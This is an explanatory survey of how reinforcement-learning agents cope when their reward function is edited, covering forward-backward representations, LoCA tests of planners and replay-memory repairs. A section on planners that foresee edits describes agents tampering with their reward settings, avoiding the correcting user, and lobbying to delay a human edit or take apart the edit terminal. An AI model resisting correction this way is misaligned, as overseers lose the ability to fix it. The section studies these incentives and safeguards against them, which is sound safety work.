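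Many objectives cannot be described as reaching a particular state. The goals that Lake and colleagues listed for Frostbite include scoring exactly 300, which can be described this way because the screen displays the score, and surviving as long as possible, which has no final state to aim for. Frans and colleagues introduced *functional reward encoding* in 2024 to handle such objectives, and it comes closest to using a whole reward function as an input. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe it, one network compresses a list of sample states and their rewards into a short vector, and a second network learns values and actions for each vector, using a form of Q-learning. The designers have to decide which rewards to train on. Frans and colleagues used goals, weighted sums of state variables and the outputs of random neural networks, in the hope that later rewards would resemble some of these.

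### From a reward function to a vector

*Zero-shot reinforcement learning* is the name for methods that produce a policy for a newly specified reward without further training or planning. Most of the recent work builds on *forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. The method returns to Dayan's table of expected visits but learns a compressed version of it for a whole family of policies. Each policy $\pi_z$ in the family has a label $z$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Two networks approximate the visits:

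$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The backward network $B$ summarises the state it might arrive at, and $\rho(s')$ is the frequency of that state in the training data. Multiplying the visits by a reward and adding up gives

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top\underbrace{\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')}_{z_r}$$

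The reward function enters this expression only through the vector $z_r$, the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the data. The method also uses $z_r$ to select the policy to follow, $\pi_{z_r}$. Training makes each $\pi_z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, so $\pi_z$ is the best policy for the reward that $z$ encodes.

An engineer who wants to change the behaviour of a trained agent therefore proceeds as follows:

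1. Take a sample of states from the training data and compute the new reward for each.
2. Pass each state through $B$, multiply the output by that state's reward, and average the results to get $z_r$.
3. Give the agent $z_r$ as an input alongside each observation.

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, used 5,120 states in the first step. None of the steps changes any weights, but someone has to carry them out. If an engineer edits the reward function and nobody recomputes the vector, the agent keeps using the old one, and its behaviour stays the same, as a frozen DQN's would.

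Reversing the sign of the reward turns $z_r$ into $-z_r$. The agent then uses $F(s,a,-z_r)$, which describes the visits of a policy that training has already fitted to the reversed reward. The negated outputs of a DQN, by contrast, are still based on the old policy. As long as the networks are accurate, this agent does not rely on out-of-date visits, which caused the corridor agent's error.

Touati and Ollivier proved that the selected policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the factorisation is exact for every $z$ and every policy is optimal for its own label. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore say the method can, in theory, represent any reward function. But an exact factorisation generally needs as many dimensions as there are states, and Bendib and colleagues used 50 by default. With so few dimensions, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features.

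When the vector that encodes the reward has fewer dimensions than there are states, some different rewards have to share a vector. Suppose an agent in the corridor with two exits has one feature for reaching either exit and another for reaching the end of the short branch. If the exits are equally common in the data, rewards of 1 for A and 6 for B give the first feature a weight of 3.5, and so do rewards of 6 for A and 1 for B. In both cases the agent enters the corridor, because 3.5 is more than the 2 it would get from the short branch, but it has no reason to prefer either exit. If it picks the wrong one, it gets only 1. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proved that the agent does best by following the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share the vector, weighted by how likely each one is. How well an agent adapts therefore depends on which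 rewards its designers considered likely, even if they never stated this.

Training uses temporal-difference updates. Each update takes a recorded move, a randomly drawn $z$ and an unrelated state, and adjusts the networks' prediction of how often the agent will visit that state. A target network supplies the prediction for the next step, as in DQN. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the program cannot compare every action, so it trains another network to choose actions. Bendib and colleagues trained theirs with TD3, a standard model-free algorithm.

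Whether the resulting agent is model-free depends partly on the definition. It never predicts the next state or searches through possible actions, but its networks contain predictions about future states. Jensen places the successor representation between model-free and model-based methods. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reserves "model-free" for methods that distil future rewards into a value function or policy, and calls methods that distil future states into a model "multi-step model-based". Under that definition, the universal value functions are model-free but the forward-backward agent is not.

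### Scores on new tasks

Researchers usually test these agents on ExORL, a collection of recorded movements of simulated robots. Exploration programs produced the recordings without any information about the test tasks. An agent trains on the recordings, receives the reward for a task such as walking or jumping, and has to perform the task immediately. The highest possible score is 1,000.

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) compares the original forward-backward method with the paper's own version, BREEZE, which keeps the policy close to actions found in the data and uses more expressive networks. The table gives average scores for a two-legged walker, a robot arm (Jaco) that has to reach one of four positions, and a four-legged robot. All the data come from one exploration program, which seeks out unfamiliar states.

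| Training data | Method | Walker | Jaco arm | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recordings | Forward-backward | 661 | 32 | 671 |
| Full recordings | BREEZE | 693 | 84 | 725 |
| 100,000 steps | Forward-backward | 264 | 7 | 176 |
| 100,000 steps | BREEZE | 525 | 36 | 474 |

The agents had never trained on the rewards for these tasks, so the scores for the two walking robots show that immediate redirection can work well beyond small examples. The arm scored badly under every condition. The source of the recordings mattered as much as their number. When the full recordings came from a different exploration program, the original method's score on the quadruped fell from 671 to 222, and BREEZE's fell from 725 to 389.

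These figures somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods, because Zheng and colleagues tested each agent repeatedly during training and reported its best average score on the test tasks. An engineer who learns the new reward only after training could not use test scores to choose when to stop training.

The comparison also leaves out agents trained on a single task with its true reward, so it does not measure what an agent loses by preparing for many rewards at once. Bendib and colleagues include such an agent, trained with TD3 on the same recordings, as the target for zero-shot methods. Their improved training brought the weakest of these methods closer to it. They plot its score as a line but do not tabulate it, so their results are better evidence that a gap exists than of its exact size.

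Di Ventura and colleagues examined the sources of error in a grid of 104 states, which was small enough for them to compute the correct answers. The methods they compared had similar total errors. For example, one method avoided errors in representing the reward, but larger errors elsewhere offset this advantage.

### What the training has to cover

An agent that can respond to many rewards has to prepare for them beforehand. Bendib and colleagues made two million updates to train the forward and backward networks and another million to train the policy, on recordings of ten million steps. They found that much of this effort can go to waste. The usual procedure draws the training vectors $z$ at random from all directions, but a robot's body and the laws of physics allow its behaviour to vary in only some of them. The average variance in return between policies, for a randomly drawn task,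 is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how much the possible behaviours differ along direction $i$. If they differed by 1 unit along five directions and not at all along the rest, this average would be 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 0.005 with 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return on most training tasks, and noise drowns out the difference. In the experiments, scores on two of the three robots collapsed at 750 and 1,000 dimensions. Simply enlarging the vector so that fewer rewards have to share one can therefore make the agent worse.

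Bendib and colleagues instead drew the training tasks from short stretches of the recordings, choosing rewards that favoured what the robot had done in each stretch. This raised scores by an average of 20%. In one comparison, the two-legged Cheetah robot's score rose from 464 to 579, the walker's from 560 to 611 and the quadruped's from 634 to 704. Mixing the random tasks back in lowered the scores again. But the test tasks were standing, walking, running, flipping and jumping, which are kinds of behaviour the recordings were likely to contain. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrepresent behaviour that is possible but rarely recorded. An engineer who edits a reward to stop an agent doing what it usually does may need that rarer behaviour.

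Gaps in the data also cause errors that are harder to notice. In one of Jeen's tests, an agent had to learn to reach two goals from recordings that contained no leftward moves. The original forward-backward method overestimated the value of the missing moves and failed to reach either goal. A modified version that lowered the values of unrecorded moves reached both, so the recordings contained enough information. In another test, the predicted values rose as the recordings became smaller and poorer, while the agent's actual scores stayed low. Zheng and colleagues also found that the trained networks often predicted a negative number of future visits, which is impossible.

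An agent can avoid depending on old recordings by collecting its own data, but then it must explore without knowing what the later tasks will be. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated four-legged robot. When the robot explored by following randomly chosen vectors, its data became less varied, its scores on new tasks fell, and it dragged its feet. A penalty for unnatural movement stopped the dragging but reduced exploration further, possibly because the robot could avoid the penalty by standing still. Hu and colleagues then made the robot aim more often for states it had rarely visited. With this change and the penalty, the learned policies worked on a real robot without further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a similar agent that controls a humanoid robot and learned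 partly from recordings of behaviour. Users can give it either a reward or a movement to imitate.

A reward may also depend on something the features leave out. The averaging step still produces a vector, and the agent acts on the nearest reward it can represent, but its behaviour doesn't show that the reward was substituted. An engineer can check for this before running the agent by using the vector to reconstruct each sampled state's reward and comparing it with the intended one. The check works only if the states are accurate. When Jeen added noise to the observations that the backward network received, the agent identified the wrong task.

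The method cannot handle some objectives, because no reward that adds up over time can express them. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with one state and two actions that should use both equally often. Any fixed reward either favours one action or makes every mixture equally good, so no fixed reward singles out the even mixture. The paper's version trains policies that act partly at random, then searches among the vectors for the policy that best meets the objective. The search needs no new training, but it takes more computation than averaging over a sample of states.

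Jeen tested whether further training helps pretrained agents that perform a new task poorly. The agents had first been trained on 100,000 steps of random movement, and Jeen continued their training on a much better set of recordings. After 250,000 updates, they did no better than agents trained from scratch on the better recordings. In a separate test, agents that kept learning from 250,000 steps of their own new experience did not consistently improve on their initial scores.

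## Whether planning agents switch at once, 1990 to 2024

Forward-backward agents can respond to a new reward immediately because they have trained for many rewards beforehand. A planner should not need that preparation, because it can calculate its new behaviour once an engineer has edited its reward model. From 2020 onwards, researchers tested whether modern planning agents adapt this way when the reward changes in one place, and found that the best-known ones did not.

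### Planning after an edit

The standard planning method for small problems is *value iteration*. The program goes through the states and replaces each stored value with the best one that the model predicts:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat p$ the predicted probability of reaching $s'$. The program can update a state without the agent visiting it. Suppose an engineer changes the predicted reward at the end of the ten-move corridor from 4 to 1. If the program works backwards from the exit, one pass lowers the corridor's value at the fork to 1, and the agent takes the other branch in the next episode. In the worst order, the correction moves back one step per pass, so the program needs up to ten passes, but these take only computing time. Value iteration also avoids the successor agent's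 mistake in the corridor with two exits, because it recomputes the best exit under the new rewards.

Sutton's Dyna (1990, 1991) combines planning with model-free learning. A Dyna agent updates its values after each real step, as a Q-learning agent does, and also records in a model what followed the action. Between real steps, the program generates imagined steps from the model and uses them to update the values in the same way. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Dyna agent with an edited reward model still needs 110 walks to abandon the corridor, but all of them can be imagined. How soon it switches therefore depends on how many imagined steps the program runs for each real one, and where they start.

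In these examples the engineer gives the agent the new reward. If the engineer changes only the external rule, even a perfect planner has to walk the corridor 11 times before it switches, like the successor agent that had to learn the new reward for itself. The planner needs new experience only of the place where the reward changed.

### A test with two exits

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this ability, modelled on experiments with animals and people. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has exits at opposite ends, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The experimenters later cut the reward of 4 to 1. The rewards match those in the corridor example, but here the agent can walk to either exit from almost anywhere. In their gridworld of 25 by 4 squares, the discount factor is 0.97, so an exit with twice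 the reward is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away. The cut therefore reverses the best direction in nearly every square, although it changes the reward at only one exit.

The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains with the original rewards until everything it has learned stops changing.
2. The reward at the first exit drops to 1. Every episode now starts near that exit, behind a one-way passage, so the agent sees only this small zone whatever it does.
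3. Episodes start in places from which the agent can explore the whole environment, still with the new rewards.

By the end of the second phase, the agent has ample evidence that the first exit gives a reward of only 1. A planner can combine this with what it has already learned about the rest of the grid. A Q-learning agent corrects its values inside the zone, but its values elsewhere still lead it to the first exit.

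During the third phase, the experimenters pause training at intervals, start the agent roughly midway between the exits, and record the fraction $f_i$ of test episodes in which it reaches the second exit within a time limit. The *LoCA regret* is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(1-f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests come every 500 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then 1 from there on, the regret is 750. An agent that heads for the right exit from the start of the third phase has a regret of zero.

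The table gives gridworld results in thousands of steps. The middle column is for agents that learned the new task without the first two phases. Sarsa is a model-free method like Q-learning, except that it updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The version here uses eligibility traces with $\lambda = 0.95$. "Single-state planning" learns the same model as full value iteration but updates only the value of the agent's current state at each step.

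| Method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(0.95) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Sarsa(0.95), learning rate cut tenfold | 283.95 | 134.82 |
| Full value iteration | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Full value iteration, learning rate cut tenfold | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| Full value iteration, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0.00 |
| Single-state planning | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Single-state planning, ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |

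The experimenters created the extra states by adding a random variable that had no effect on movement or reward, to imitate an agent with a poor representation of its surroundings. When learning from scratch, the planner with the extra states did about as well as Sarsa without them, so ordinary learning speed would not have distinguished planning from model-free learning, but the LoCA regret did.

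The planners' zero regret shows that they needed no further experience elsewhere once their reward models were correct. Sarsa did need that experience, and cutting its learning rate tenfold made its regret about nine times as large. Zero regret does not mean that the planners corrected their reward models immediately. A planner with a tenth of the learning rate takes about ten times as long to do so, but it finishes in the second phase, before regret is counted.

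### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero, a DeepMind agent, achieved the best results of its time on Atari games with a learned model. At each move it searches a tree of possible futures and, at the end of each branch, adds a learned estimate of the value beyond that point. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car with two exits. The first was the top of the hill, and the second was the bottom, where the car had to be almost at rest. Near the top, the simulation turned every action into a push towards the exit, so the car could not leave that zone.

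Sarsa had a LoCA regret of 7,300 steps on this task, while MuZero had 2,240 in its best setting and between 2,460 and 6,120 in others. MuZero's regret depended on how much random noise was added to the choice of first moves in its search. Too little noise raised the regret, and too much prevented MuZero from learning the correct policy. Doubling the number of simulated futures per move from 50 to 100 made no substantial difference. MuZero therefore adapted faster than the model-free method but still needed experience outside the zone, on a task far simpler than most Atari games.

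A further gridworld experiment by Van Seijen and colleagues suggested a reason. Agents used models that predicted the state one, two or five steps ahead. When the agents learned from scratch, longer predictions reduced regret from 42.98 to 40.25 and then 34.51. In the LoCA test, longer predictions increased regret from 1.68 to 24.87 and then 34.77. A one-step prediction depends only on the action, but a five-step prediction also depends on what the agent usually does in the next four steps. The multi-step models had therefore learned what happens when the agent follows its old policy.

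### From a score to a yes-or-no verdict

Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, van Seijen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, revised the test and stopped using regret as a graded measure. They objected that the score depended on arbitrary choices, such as the time limit and where the test episodes start. In an environment with random events, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong exit and incurs some regret. More fundamentally, they objected that regret accumulates in the third phase, when the agent sees the whole environment again. Almost any learner adapts under those conditions, and better exploration or a better representation speeds this up without any planning. A regret of zero still identifies an agent that adapted in the second phase, but scores of 2.24 for MuZero and 7.30 for Sarsa do not show that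 MuZero came three times as close to ideal planning.

In the revised version, the experimenters test the agent throughout all three phases and compare its average return with that of the best policy. They call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best return in both the first and second phases. If it never does well in the first phase, they draw no conclusion.

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple planners on a gridworld where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only the first adapted. It used a one-step model and updated randomly chosen states. The second used the same model but updated only the current state, like the single-state planner whose LoCA regret had been just 1.72. The third updated randomly chosen states with a two-step model.

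In the second phase, Sarsa kept going to the first exit and collected only 1, while the failed planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

Their failures have different causes. The planner that updates only its current state never leaves the zone during the second phase, so it cannot change its values for states outside it, even though its model contains everything needed to work out the new policy. Wan and colleagues believe that MuZero's result is partly due to old value estimates. When MuZero searches from a position, it stores the resulting value estimate in memory and later trains its value function on stored estimates. It makes no new searches outside the zone during the second phase, so the training targets for those positions still date from when the exit gave a reward of 4.

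The two-step planner can update any state, but its model predicts moves under the old policy. For example, an agent in the middle of the grid may consider a step towards the second exit. In training, it nearly always followed such a step with one back towards the first exit. The model therefore predicts that after two steps the agent will probably be back in the middle, so the planner greatly undervalues the route to the second exit. Stored visits mislead a successor agent for the same reason.

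### Old memories and forgotten places

The other two causes appeared in agents that learn their models with neural networks. PlaNet chooses each action by comparing many imagined action sequences, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience and uses it to choose actions. Wan and colleagues tested both on Reacher, a task in which the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and must move the tip of a two-part arm onto a target. They put targets in opposite corners and a one-way zone around one of them.

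Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted in the second phase. Like DQN, they learn from a memory of past steps. The experimenters tried a memory large enough to hold everything from the start of training, and also tried emptying the memory when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement.

With the full memory, the reward model learned from both old records in which the target gave 4 and new ones in which it gave 1. In a later experiment of the same kind, DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for that target at the end of the second phase. The other target gave 2, so even a perfect planner using these predictions would have chosen the wrong target. In the original experiment, DreamerV2 still hadn't switched away from the worse target after much longer training in the third phase.

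Emptying the memory corrected the prediction for the first target but ruined the predictions everywhere else. A network shares its weights between states, so training it on one small area can overwrite what it has learned about others, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A large memory prevents this by mixing in old records from everywhere, but some of those records have become false. Shrinking the memory removes the false records, but also true ones from places the agent no longer visits.

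An engineer who deliberately edits the reward function can avoid this dilemma by relabelling the full memory. But this would not help an agent whose value updates or predictions are tied to its old behaviour. An agent that has to discover the change also cannot relabel its memory until it knows the new rule.

Wan and colleagues also built a planner that avoided all four problems on Mountain Car. It was a modified form of Dyna with a linear model in which each state activates only a few features, so learning about one place barely affects the others. An earlier linear version, which planned from combinations of features that corresponded to no real state, had failed to adapt. The modified version planned from states the agent had visited and came close to the best return in the second phase, even when a random action determined half of the car's moves. When they replaced the linear model with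 a neural network, the agent did not adapt well with any of the memory sizes they tried. When they prolonged the second phase, the network eventually forgot the reward at the second exit altogether.

### Repairing the memory or the model

The next repair changed which records the program deletes. Normally, when the memory is full, the program deletes the oldest record, wherever it comes from. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the number of records from each neighbourhood of states. When a new record would exceed the limit, the program deletes the oldest one nearby. Records of the new rewards at the first exit therefore replace records of the old rewards there, and records from the rest of the environment remain.

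The program needs to know which states are neighbours, but two screens can look alike and still be many moves apart. The researchers trained a separate network on random movement at the start, so that it gave similar vectors to states one action apart and more distant vectors to other states. They then kept this network unchanged and used the distance between vectors to define a neighbourhood.

With this memory, a neural version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car while storing only about 30,000 records. The best ordinary memory held 4.5 million records, and the agent using it still failed. On an 8-by-8 grid that the agent saw as an image, the figures were about 25,600 and 1.8 million. Two agents with large ordinary memories briefly did well on this grid, when new records from the zone outnumbered the old ones there but the memory still contained enough records from elsewhere. They got worse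 as further training pushed out the remaining useful records.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so deleting single records would leave gaps. Instead, the program blanks out the stale reward but keeps the movement data around it, which still correctly shows how the arm behaves. Both agents then adapted on Reacher. DreamerV2's predicted reward for the first target fell to about 1, and the agent retained what it had learned about the other target.

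Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only reward changes, in places that were easy to explore. If a change also affected how the agent moves, the distances between states could change, and the fixed network would then identify the wrong neighbours. Reaching a target in Reacher takes about 25 actions on average, so these results don't show that DreamerV2 would adapt in tasks that need much longer plans.

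Deleting old records gradually also takes time. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model into parts that the program can correct separately. The program first groups states by the rewards the agent receives there. In the experiments it consistently found three groups: the first exit, the second exit and everywhere else. Each group gets its own list of records and its own *reward head*, the last part of the network, which turns shared features into a predicted reward. When an unexpected reward arrives, the program identifies the group, clears that group's old records, freezes the rest of the model and retrains the group's head.

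Agents with partial models adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting, whether they used Dyna, PlaNet or Dreamer. Agents with three separate models needed three times the memory and running time of an ordinary agent, but the version with three heads needed about the same as the ordinary one. The results were similar when Alver and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, and when they also made the zone slippery after the change.

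The LoCA test favours this method because it has a few clearly different rewards and changes one of them. Grouping by reward would be less natural in an Atari game where hundreds of situations earn points. The method also relies on detecting that the new reward is abnormal, which could be harder if an edit replaced one familiar reward with another.

Old records can slow a planning agent even when no reward rule changes. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, let a Dreamer agent with a built-in bonus for exploration roam an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then added a ball. It took ten times as long to touch the ball as an agent whose arena had contained one from the start, whereas animals investigate an object sooner if it is new. The researchers traced the delay to the memory, from which the program drew all records with equal probability,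 so those of the ball made up a small share of training. Their replacement favours records that the program has seldom used or that the model predicts badly:

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p_i$ is the priority of record $i$, $v_i$ is how often the program has used it, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's error on it, and the other symbols are constants. With this rule, the agent's performance on the object test improved more than sixfold. But adding the ball to the arena did not make the old records wrong. After a reward edit, once the model had learned the new rewards, it would predict the obsolete ones badly, so the rule would give those old records more weight.

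### Planners that foresee the edit

In the LoCA experiments, the reward changes regardless of what the agent does, and the agent's training gives it no way to predict the change. A planner that models the people who maintain its reward function could predict an edit and how its own actions would affect that edit. It may then have a reason to prevent or cause the edit, even if it would adapt perfectly afterwards.

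Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem with a gridworld in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\,(\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\,(\text{rocks in the goal})$$

Each setting $\Theta$ is either −1 or +1. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip a setting itself by stepping on a particular square. An agent that maximises the total reward it will receive sets both to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

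One remedy is to judge every possible future by the reward function in force at the moment of planning. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the settings at that time, and $k$ the time when the agent makes its plan. The agent then replaces the first of these objectives with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Editing the reward function no longer brings the agent reward directly. But after an edit the agent will act on the new function, and those actions will be mistakes by the standard of its present one. An agent that takes this into account still has a reason to protect its present reward function. That incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it would follow its present function forever. Everitt and colleagues also describe two designs that treat the right reward function as something to find out.

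| What the agent maximises | Best behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| The present reward function, allowing for later edits | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| The present reward function, ignoring later edits | Neither avoids the user nor flips the settings, and collects diamonds |
| Its best estimate of what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
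| The function that would result if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the third row has no reason to avoid the user, but it does not seek the correction either. After the correction, it plans with the new settings. The last two designs can prepare for an edit, which may make them more careful about side effects, but they may also ignore it. An agent that estimates the user's wishes relies on the designer's assumptions about how those wishes produce feedback. If these assumptions are wrong, it can dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that uses a fixed safe policy as its reference can ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

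The third design has no incentive to influence its future reward function as long as two conditions hold. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must reward states of the world, not its own settings. The first condition could fail if people could read the agent's reward function. The agent might then have an incentive to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

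The analysis identifies what would increase an agent's reward, but not which systems could discover it. In principle, a model-free agent could also learn by trial and error to step on the square that flips a setting. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later edits, while some variants of Sarsa may take them into account. This is plausible because Q-learning's update rule assumes that the agent will take the action that now looks best, whereas Sarsa's uses the action the agent actually takes.

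Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives a numerical example of resistance to an edit. A planning agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars per step. A petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car earns 1. After the agent's sixth action, people use an input terminal to change the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can postpone this change by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and spending the remaining resources on lobbying.

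Suppose that two rounds of lobbying delay the edit by one step. The agent gives up two petrol cars, worth 4 points, but in the extra step it can earn 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones, so it gains 6 points overall, ignoring discounting. In Holtman's simulations, an agent lobbies if it has no safeguard, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the edit never happens. If the new reward function gave more points than the old one, the agent would have a motive to manipulate people into installing it, for the same reason.

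Holtman's safeguard adds a balancing term to the reward at the moment of an edit:

$$R_{\text{new}} + V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is the value the agent could still obtain if the old reward function stayed in force, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is the value it could obtain under the new one. In the factory, 19 steps remain when the edit arrives on schedule. Again without discounting, they are worth 380 points under the old function and 190 under the new one. The balancing term adds the missing 190 points, so the agent loses no points because of the edit. With this term, the agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was, and it switched to electric cars after the edit. Holtman proved that such an agent always chooses the action that would be best if its present reward function were permanent, provided that the terminal works as specified.

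An agent that plans as if its present reward function were permanent has no reason to keep anything that only a later function would need. Holtman lists the risk that it dismantles equipment it has no current use for, or takes the terminal apart for spare parts. In the factory, it could scrap the electric-car line before the edit and then be unable to build the cars that the new function rewards.

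## How fast trained networks relearn, 2018 to 2026

Like Holtman's factory agent, a neural network can lose something that a later reward function would need, because training on one objective may leave it less able to learn another. This is called *plasticity loss*. The same training may also have taught the network features that it can reuse. Suppose the engineer who flipped the sign of the reward in Breakout has relabelled the memory and raised the exploration rate, so that neither causes any further delay. The engineer can now continue from the trained weights or start again from random ones. Continuing keeps the useful features, but the network starts with the wrong values and may have lost plasticity. Experiments have found that earlier training can speed up or slow down relearning, depending on what changes between the old task and the new one.

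### Head starts on altered games

Atari cartridges came with several versions of each game, which players selected with switches on the console. Rusu and colleagues used all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They trained a form of Rainbow on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps, then tested it on the other versions, first without further training (*zero-shot transfer*) and then after another 10 million steps on the new version (*fine-tuning*). For comparison, they trained fresh networks on each version for 10 million steps and for 200 million.

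In most versions, the fine-tuned agent outscored both the agent without further training and the fresh network trained for 10 million steps, so the old weights usually helped, though by widely varying amounts. In Freeway, fresh networks also learned to play well within 10 million steps, which left less room for a head start. Small changes to a game could sharply reduce zero-shot transfer. In Space Invaders, the largest drop came from a switch that widens the player's cannon, making it easier to hit. The basic version was often not the best starting point. When Rusu and colleagues picked at random among the three agents from other versions that transferred best, the median score without further training was over 40% of what an agent reached with 200 million steps on the new version. This was better than starting from the basic version, but identifying those three agents requires some play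 on the new version.

Few of the switches affect the scoring:

| Game | Changes to how the game behaves | Changes to the display | Changes to the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Wider cannon, moving shields, faster or zigzagging bombs | Invisible invaders | None |
| Breakout | Narrower paddle, a ball the player can steer or catch, a ball that passes through bricks | Invisible wall, a clock in place of the score | Two alternative rules for how points accumulate |
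| Freeway | Heavier traffic, varying speeds, a longer knock-back after a collision | None | None |

Timed Breakout comes closest to a reward edit. The ball and paddle move exactly as in the basic game, but the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible instead of clearing two walls while losing few balls. The agent trained on the basic game scored higher on this version, without any training on it, than agents that had trained on it for 200 million steps. Rusu and colleagues were surprised by how poorly those agents did, so the result partly reflects a weak comparison. It also reflects an easy change, since breaking bricks still earns points, whereas flipping the sign of the reward would penalize it.

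### What HackAtari measures

*HackAtari* creates variations by overwriting parts of the console's memory while a game runs. Its 2024 version offered 50 variations of 16 games. The table gives average scores for some of them. The agents used PPO, a policy gradient method, and trained for 10 million frames. The human averages come from at least three players per game, who had practised only the original game.

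| Variation | Agent on the original game | Same agent on the variation | Agent trained on the variation | Humans, original and variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing with one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 and −12.8 |
| Pong with an opponent that stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 and −12.2 |
| Freeway with cars of one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 and 29.3 |
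| Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 and 6,149 |
| Kangaroo without enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 and 12,200 |

In Pong, the agent had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, which is usually level with the ball, so it missed the ball once the opponent stopped moving. A reward edit would leave that correlation intact, so the shortcut would keep working. In Kangaroo, agents usually earn points by punching monkeys and never learn to reach the young kangaroo at the top. Removing the monkeys also removes that source of reward, as a reward edit might. But agents trained without monkeys from the start also scored 0, so if an experienced agent failed to relearn there, poor exploration would be enough to explain it.

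Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They tested several kinds of trained agent on variations that were mostly easier than the originals. The strongest, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. In a study with 128 participants, people clearly improved on 13 of the 15. However, the agents' weights were frozen, whereas the participants played each variation for 15 minutes and could learn as they went. At least one information page also told them what had changed (all the cars had stopped). The study therefore shows how badly frozen agents cope with a changed game, but it doesn't compare how fast agents and people learn.

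A few of these variations change payoffs. One for Bank Heist replaces two of the banks with police cars and sets the reward for a robbery at 50 points. In a variation of Asterix that swaps the main character for Obelix, random play scores about 2,060 points instead of 219, so the same behaviour evidently earns far more. Blüml and colleagues did not retrain the agents on either variation.

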